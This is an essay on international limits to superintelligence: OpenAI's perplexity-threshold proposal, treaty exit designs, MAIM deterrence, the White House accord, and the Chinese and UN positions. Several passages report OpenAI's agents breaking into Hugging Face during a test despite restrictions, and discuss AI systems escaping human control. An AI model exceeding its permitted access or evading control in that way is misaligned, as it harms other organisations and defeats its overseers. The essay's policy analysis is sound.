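OpenAI proposed something like this on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the limits even if alignment succeeds, because they argue that a perfectly aligned system could still escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

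According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would use a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

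Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores mean better predictions. An engineer gives the model a passage and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The average of −log p over the passage is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

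Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not weaken as algorithms improve, because perplexity reflects the result of training rather than the resources used. Pachocki argues that perplexity would remain useful even if AI systems did most of the development.

But a perplexity limit would be difficult to write into an agreement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to below 0.8, and that skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged during that drop. Because a change of about 0.2 covered so much progress, a limit might need to be accurate to a few hundredths. Companies also train and test on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki concedes, as Mint's *Explained* reports, that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which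 a model works through a problem step by step before answering, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system. For now, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

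At present the proposal binds nobody. OpenAI addresses it to developers and asks its competitors to make the same commitment, but leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. Pachocki has suggested no figure or date for the first limit. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes a post in which Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of its present effect, though a standard that made developers prove their safeguards before continuing would be a real restriction if governments adopted it with actual numbers.

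### What the companies would gain

Critics suspect that companies call for pacing because it suits them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing when Amodei published his first essay. Describing a product as almost too powerful to build also advertises it. Some academics had already doubted the warnings after Anthropic wrote about recursive self-improvement in June. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", Scientific American reported. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw continuing progress in Anthropic's evidence, but no great leap.

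Whether pacing would benefit the leading companies depends on the kind of limit. A limit on speed would keep every company in roughly its current position. Amodei presents this as an advantage, writing that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A smaller American company might think such a limit protects Anthropic and OpenAI, and China has an even stronger reason to object. A limit on capability, like the one OpenAI proposes, would stop the leaders first and let others catch up.

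The companies have also already made some sacrifices. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. These are the companies' own accounts, but a firm interested only in publicity could have found a way to get it that did less harm to its business. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason for governments to choose the evaluators and set the limits themselves, though it does not show that the warnings are false.

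### An agreement with a planned end

An agreement can also be narrower in duration. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how states would decide when to lift agreed limits. The example is a hypothetical compute cap, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, signed by the NATO countries and China. Nobody could enforce it by switching off another country's chips, and the parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

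Finke points out that governments might agree on a cap for different reasons. One might fear that AI systems acting on their own could cause human extinction. Others might worry about military AI and the failure of nuclear deterrence, terrorists using AI to engineer a pandemic, or unemployment. They could sign the same text and then disagree about when it had achieved its purpose, since a technique that kept AI systems under control would not help people who had lost their jobs.

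None of the earlier arms control and environmental treaties Finke examined sets out conditions under which its purpose is fulfilled and the whole agreement ends. Finke therefore compares seven possible arrangements for lifting the limits, rating each on how accurately it would track the real risk, how easily the parties could verify it, how much sovereignty it would leave them, and how well similar arrangements have worked before.

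| Arrangement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Individual withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
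| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety and preparedness is the most accurate test of when to lift the limits, but nobody yet knows how to define it. Finke considers asking a council of experts to judge the overall risk, but warns that governments might not sign if outsiders could overrule them. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether paid testers can still trick a model into producing harmful output. A period without incidents would be easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. A quiet period under the limits is also poor evidence of what would happen without them.

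Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. The notice period is a third as long as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

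A planned exit could make signing easier because governments' knowledge of AI is changing quickly. A leader who doubts the danger or expects large economic benefits may accept five years of limits but not an open-ended halt. Finke adds that a state with no legal way out is more likely to break the agreement.

The exit also weakens the agreement. Companies that expected the limits to end would spend the five years preparing to train larger models and lobbying their governments against an extension. A government that wanted to resume could refuse to agree on new conditions and wait for the term to run out. Finke suggests that approval by only some of the parties might be enough to start the next phase, but the United States and China would probably both insist that their approval be required, so each would keep its veto.

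### Whether small steps would lead to larger ones

Small steps might also take the place of larger ones. A president who has set up a hotline can tell worried voters that he has acted, and a company with embedded evaluators can argue that it doesn't need a law. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could serve both purposes. But Amodei went from proposing voluntary evaluators to asking for legislation within two months, although no government has yet followed him.

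The risk depends on what the small step is. An incident hotline would be useful under any policy, but it would not bring a limit on training closer. The tools that the letter's signatories want would, because inspectors would need them to enforce a slow pace, a five-year cap or a complete ban. People who disagree about the final treaty can therefore still support the same research now.

Time is the larger problem. States usually agree to study a problem first and add binding limits later, but Finke rejects that sequence for AI because the technology moves too fast. The five-year plan instead sets limits at the start and leaves the conditions for lifting them until later. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. Scher and colleagues estimate that the tools for monitoring chips remotely could take longer than that to develop, so even if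 governments funded the work immediately, AI progress could accelerate before they had any means of controlling it.

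## The case against binding international limits

The Trump administration opposes binding international limits on AI, whether all at once or in stages. It mainly argues that America's lead over China protects the country better than a treaty would. Other opponents think that rival states can deter one another without an agreement, that the danger is too doubtful or too vague to regulate, or that enforcement would itself be dangerous. These opponents differ widely in how seriously they take superintelligence, since some expect states to sabotage each other over it and others think the idea is confused.

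### Staying ahead of China

Trump set out the domestic side of his policy in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June. In it he attributes America's lead to the talent of its AI industry and to his refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". In an earlier order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he wrote that this lead would promote American security and "dominance across many domains".

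In the June order, Trump treats AI as a potential danger. He tells agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and asks the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and Trump adds in the order that nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licences or permits for new models. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version, Fortune (2026) reported.

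The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require developers to get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before a large training run. The US government is unwilling to make its own companies get an American permit, so it is far from agreeing to make them get Chinese approval as well.

Trump applied the same reasoning abroad on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he called SI, his term for AI in general, the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and "almost completely good". He conceded it has "some bad elements", but said the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI". His administration does sign international agreements on AI when they protect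 America's position. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, had signed a declaration on securing sensitive technologies and supply chains.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the security argument on CNBC the next day, saying "We must stay ahead." He blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and argued that America's best defence is for its own companies to keep working at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, for The Epoch Times). If he is right, even a limit that slowed both countries equally could hurt the United States, because attackers could keep using the models they already have while defenders waited for better ones. But his account of where attacks come from is incomplete, since the agents that broke into Hugging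 Face were American.

The case for a lead becomes much stronger if AI systems come to match the best humans in every cognitive field, a level many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument before criticising it. Its supporters assume that developers could build AGI soon, and that a state with sole control of it could dominate its rivals. They also assume that a country's security depends on which state builds AGI first, and that rivals are already racing or soon will be. If AI systems begin to improve their own successors, a lead of a few months might be decisive. Slowing down might not make AI much safer, because researchers may need more capable models to learn how to align them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme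 to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even if all four assumptions hold. A state that races sacrifices some safety for speed, and finishing first gains it nothing if it loses control of its own AGI. A race also gives the state that is falling behind a reason to attack before its rival succeeds. They then question two of the assumptions. AGI may not let the winner dominate everyone else, and a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. The argument for racing is therefore strongest if China would race whatever the United States did, and the administration has not tested that by proposing limits.

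Bessent's point about defence still holds despite this reply, since banks and hospitals will need protection from hackers whether or not anyone builds AGI. But it is a better argument for exempting defensive tools from a limit than for having no limit.

### "Moderate regulations" and "Frankenstein"

Trump sounded less categorical after the summit. He told Fox News that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported. The Chinese foreign ministry also said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

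These remarks are consistent with the speech if Trump objects mainly to rules from international bodies and would accept some that he personally negotiated with Xi. That would leave room for a bilateral deal, but probably not for a ceiling on training, which would reduce the value of American AI companies more than almost any other rule.

JD Vance mocked AI industry leaders who build dangerous systems and then ask for a "one-world governance structure" to control them, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. He said anyone building Frankenstein should stop, but he wanted companies to do so voluntarily or, if it was too late for that, to give other companies the tools to defend themselves. In an October interview with NBC, he called the risks real but said that attempts at regulation were relieving developers of responsibility, according to 72news.ru's *Вэнс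 сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией коронавируса* (2026), a Russian report that relies on the news agency TASS.

Vance's complaint has some merit, because a company that has met an official standard can cite it in its defense when something goes wrong. But he has not explained how a company could stop on its own without losing customers to its competitors. That problem led the industry's employees to ask the government for help in July.

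### Deterrence by sabotage

A government could accept that a race to superintelligence is dangerous and still see no need for a treaty if it expected rivals to stop one another. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

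Suppose Chinese leaders learned that an American project was close to superintelligence. The Americans could use the system to dominate China, or they could lose control of it, which might kill everyone, including the Chinese. Beijing would therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeded, and Washington would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think stopping a rival's project would be relatively easy. Spies could tamper with a training run, hackers could disable a data centre or its power supply, and missiles could destroy the building as a last resort. Because each government knows the other could do these things, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

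"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states are deterred from seeking AI dominance because rivals could sabotage their projects. It calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could retaliate against the other. The paper argues that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. States could still compete in ordinary uses of AI, and would cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. They would not have to trust their rivals or ratify a treaty.

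Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nobody can mistake a large missile attack for something else, but a training run that leads to superintelligence might look like any other until it is over. A government that waited for certainty could act too late, and one that acted on suspicion could attack a harmless data centre. Sabotage might also only delay a developer, who can store copies of a model's weights elsewhere and start again. Governments that feared sabotage would hide and fortify their data centres, making it even harder for rivals to judge what was happening inside.

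Misjudgement could be disastrous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, along with losing control of AGI and the misuse of AGI by whoever controls it. Defenders of MAIM can answer that hacking and tampering fall well short of war, and that a government might give up a project it expected rivals to disrupt repeatedly. This is plausible for projects that rivals can find. But VOA reported that Wang himself, in an essay of 22 November 2026, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, deterrence would have to work against every project, because a single undetected one could endanger everybody.

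Deterrence would also work better with agreed rules. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to say in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, to build data centres far from cities, and to be more open about what they are developing. Rivals would have to negotiate much of this, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that carefully designed deterrence could accompany cooperation. The threat of sabotage is therefore a weak argument against an agreement, though it may explain why states would keep to one.

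### Doubts about the danger

Supporters of a ban and supporters of deterrence both assume that superintelligence is a serious possibility. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world much as electricity did, over decades. A company can release a new model within months, but hospitals, courts and factories take far longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

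Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capabilities from its power. An AI system can do large-scale harm only if it has the access and authority to act, and engineers have familiar ways of restricting both, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs. They prefer making society more resilient to accidents and misuse to trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. If they are right, a treaty that halted training would give up large benefits to prevent harm that would not have happened anyway.

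Other researchers, such as Riedl and Giansiracusa, have since expressed narrower doubts about recursive self-improvement. Trump went further than any of them in September, when he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, according to Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's reporting.

American policy has made the problem of definition worse. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). If the definition follows the president's usage, American officials could read a treaty banning "superintelligence" as a ban on AI in general, including spam filters.

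The objection about vagueness is easier to answer than the doubts about the danger itself, because negotiators can regulate training compute or incident reports instead. But events have weakened some of those doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, even though OpenAI had good reason to restrict them. The attack shows that a leading developer's safeguards failed, though it doesn't prove that better ones would.

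Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also has less force inside an AI company. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, think they may, that work would not have to wait for hospitals and courts to adapt. The main disagreement is whether it would produce superintelligence or run into another bottleneck, and nobody can settle that yet. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor favour gathering better evidence, including through incident reporting, so their view counts against a ban much more than against the narrower agreements.

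### The dangers of enforcement

People who take the dangers of AI seriously may still fear international control of it. Peter Thiel, a technology investor who backed Vance's Senate campaign, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that fear of catastrophe, including from AI, could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government. Vance's remark about a "one-world governance structure" expresses a milder version of the same worry.

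The worry has a technical basis, because limits on computing become more intrusive as algorithms improve. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, governments would register every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in two and a half years one chip could do the work of sixteen today. After five years, a fifteenth of a chip's computing power would be enough, and inspectors would have to monitor gaming computers. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but they require governments to monitor scientists as well as hardware.

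A treaty would also give somebody the power to decide who may use the most capable AI. The institute's draft gives that power mainly to the American and Chinese governments. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, since one breach or one bad decision would affect everyone. If the treaty allowed attacks on suspected violators, faulty intelligence could start a war over a project that did not exist.

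Past inspections are partly reassuring. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades, and chemical plants since 1997, without becoming a world government. But they check materials and facilities, and do not decide which ideas a scientist may publish. Their record is therefore better evidence about a register of large data centres than about a ban on research.

Governments would be involved in AI even without a treaty. Under Executive Order 14409, the head of an intelligence agency already uses classified tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Rivals that relied on deterrence instead of a treaty would still spy on and sabotage one another, with no agreed limits and nobody to review an attack afterwards. The objection to government involvement is strong against a halt that lasts for decades and covers research, but much weaker against temporary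 rules for the largest data centres, which few people own and which are easy to distinguish from home computers.

### The White House accord

At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards". According to MercoPress, Trump and Argentine president Javier Milei rejected pre-emptive regulation. The following week Trump presented his alternative, a one-page voluntary agreement with AI companies called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

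Trump signed the accord on 29 September. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

Each company promises to take four steps, according to the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

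1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the controls and receive the reports.

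The companies will also meet to develop common standards. For now, they have no shared auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories leave open stronger rules, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

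The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies signed it eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and their promise about unintended hacking addresses that kind of failure. The Council of Europe's convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. The auditors could also gain experience that legislators and treaty negotiators would later need.

But all six companies are American, and their promises do not restrain developers in China. The accord also does not limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one. A signatory that slowed down would still risk falling behind, which is partly why Amodei called for international coordination two weeks before he signed.

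## What China and other states want from international rules

The White House accord leaves out China, which wants states to write international rules through the United Nations, keep AI under human control and give developing countries access to the technology. China's main published proposals set no limit on how capable AI may become. Most other governments also support the UN's work on AI, but many seem more worried about being left without advanced AI than about other countries building too much of it.

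### China's official position

China sets out its programme most fully in the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China wants the UN to be "the main channel" for governing AI and calls for respect for national sovereignty and "developmental differences". It also wants governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers", to help the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) build data centres, and to promote open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

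One of the plan's thirteen points covers safety. Governments would assess risks, manage AI systems by category and tier, build a system for testing them, and share information about threats. Elsewhere in the plan, Beijing proposes platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Supporters of narrower agreements want much the same things. But the plan contains no compute threshold, no inspections, and no conditions under which a developer would have to stop.

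Xi Jinping restated China's aims on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Xi, 2026). He wanted AI to remain "always under human control" and called for early-warning and emergency systems to "forestall loss of control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing usually describes American restrictions on technology sales. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and promised 30 of those countries a Chinese weather-warning system. Chinese ministries published a plan the same day to improve access to data and computing power abroad, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government (2026).

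It is unclear how much Xi worries about the dangers that alarm Western researchers. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it his first known warning specifically about loss of control over AI. She adds that Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore agree on a sentence about human control and later find that they had meant different things by it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a small but real change in China's attitude. She says officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are close to the frontier.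 China's legal requirements for such models are still modest.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The ministry gave no date for the agreement to take effect. The aims it announced, such as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", do not commit members to any limit on AI development.

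WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, according to the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, and neither did India. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among policy specialists a week after the ceremony. Participants thought WAICO was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, although ten of the 29 founders on the list are African.

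Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies had little success. She finds this offer more attractive than most because many developing countries cannot afford the leading American models and resent following rules they did not write. But she wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

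WAICO is in tension with Beijing's argument that the UN should be the main channel. The Chinese business magazine Caixin described it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, doesn't seem to consider it a rival. He attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Beijing can use both WAICO and the UN, and in WAICO it doesn't have to negotiate with the United States.

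### Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown

Two days after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about calls like his. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive development" instead.

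The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the newspaper saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back and argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Global Times editorials are a guide to the mood in Beijing, but not government policy.

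The reply is weaker evidence against a treaty than it may appear, because Amodei's plan would have kept China behind, and nobody has publicly asked Beijing to accept a slowdown on equal terms. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that China's internet regulator has updated its safety framework to include the possibility that AI will develop beyond human control. Xi told Trump on 19 November that their countries should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

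Some Chinese scientists go further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in Beijing. They jointly called for international red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Chinese company executives have generally not asked for a slowdown, and Tanner and colleagues' participants heard them talk about superintelligence much as American executives do. State policy has focused on spreading AI through the economy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

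China's think tanks are harder to separate from the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited organisations worldwide in July 2026 to pool their methods for testing AI models. Officials probably approved that invitation, so it is better evidence of what Beijing might accept than Yao's red lines are.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

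The UN process that China supports has two parts, neither of which can make rules. The General Assembly created both by resolution in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, 2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. Its role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss cooperation.

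The United States opposed even the scientific panel. According to the United Nations, the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States and with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China, WTOP reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote shows that Washington could not stop its allies from supporting a UN body on AI. But 72 of the 193 members recorded no vote, and governments gave up nothing by voting for a panel of scientists.

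Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chair the panel. In July they presented its first report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The panel warns that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Mila, the research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, says the chairs see the report as a common baseline for all governments. Such a baseline could help negotiators, but the chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

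The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, and more than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In their summary, the co-chairs stressed the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, the protection of children and the need for cooperation.

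Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions during the preparations, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first. Because governments sign treaties, a draft that offers most of them only safety starts from a weak position.

The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the Assembly extends that mandate, the panel will keep writing reports after governments have stopped meeting to discuss them.

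### The Security Council briefing

The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose rules on every member state, because its decisions can be legally binding. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto them. The Council first met to discuss the risks of AI in 2023, when China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse". It discussed AI again in 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. France convened another meeting on 23 September 2026 and invited Amodei, Altman, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.

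Amodei suggested that countries conclude "narrow" agreements that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also suggested that they develop evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology and set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. The ban would be the easiest to agree on, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits the weapons themselves. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

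Delangue thought the biggest risk was the unequal distribution of powerful AI among companies and countries, rather than the technology itself. As an example, he said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help defend itself in the July attack because comparable American tools came with more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Many governments fear being in the same position, under attack by an AI system and unable to use the best tools against it.

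Council members did not agree on a response. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the Council should share best practices and not set up "a global regulatory scheme". Because the United States has a veto, its opposition rules out binding measures from the Council for now.

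### What other governments could offer and would demand

The European Union has the most experience of regulating frontier models, through its AI Act. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU warned against a race to the bottom and asked for timely information-sharing about frontier AI. It also promised an "AI-first approach", new "gigafactories" of computing power and a "sovereign AI ecosystem". An agreement that froze computing capacity at today's levels would end those plans and leave Europe dependent on America. The EU also bases its policy on international human rights law. China, which asks for respect for sovereignty, is unlikely to accept that law as the foundation of a treaty.

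The United Kingdom can offer technical skill and a place to negotiate. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is much smaller than the UN but includes most of the governments that matter, among them the United States, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. It is less clear what Britain would refuse. Burnham wants global principles, but his government has not adopted the ban that some MPs want, and Britain's close intelligence ties with Washington give it a reason not to join a scheme the Americans oppose.

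Canada has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and has a long record in AI research. Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers, states with some influence but less than the United States or China, must act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. Canada would presumably support common rules, provided they did not make it more dependent on those states or companies.

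India hosted the New Delhi summit, and it could persuade developing countries that would distrust a proposal from the United States or China. It would probably insist on equal status. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. India would have the same objection to an AI treaty that let two states decide which models the others may train.

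The Gulf states have money, energy and land for data centres. Oman is the only Gulf state among WAICO's founders. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out, and both rely on American chips for their large AI projects. The United States could therefore press them to register their data centres, but they would want a guaranteed supply of chips in return.

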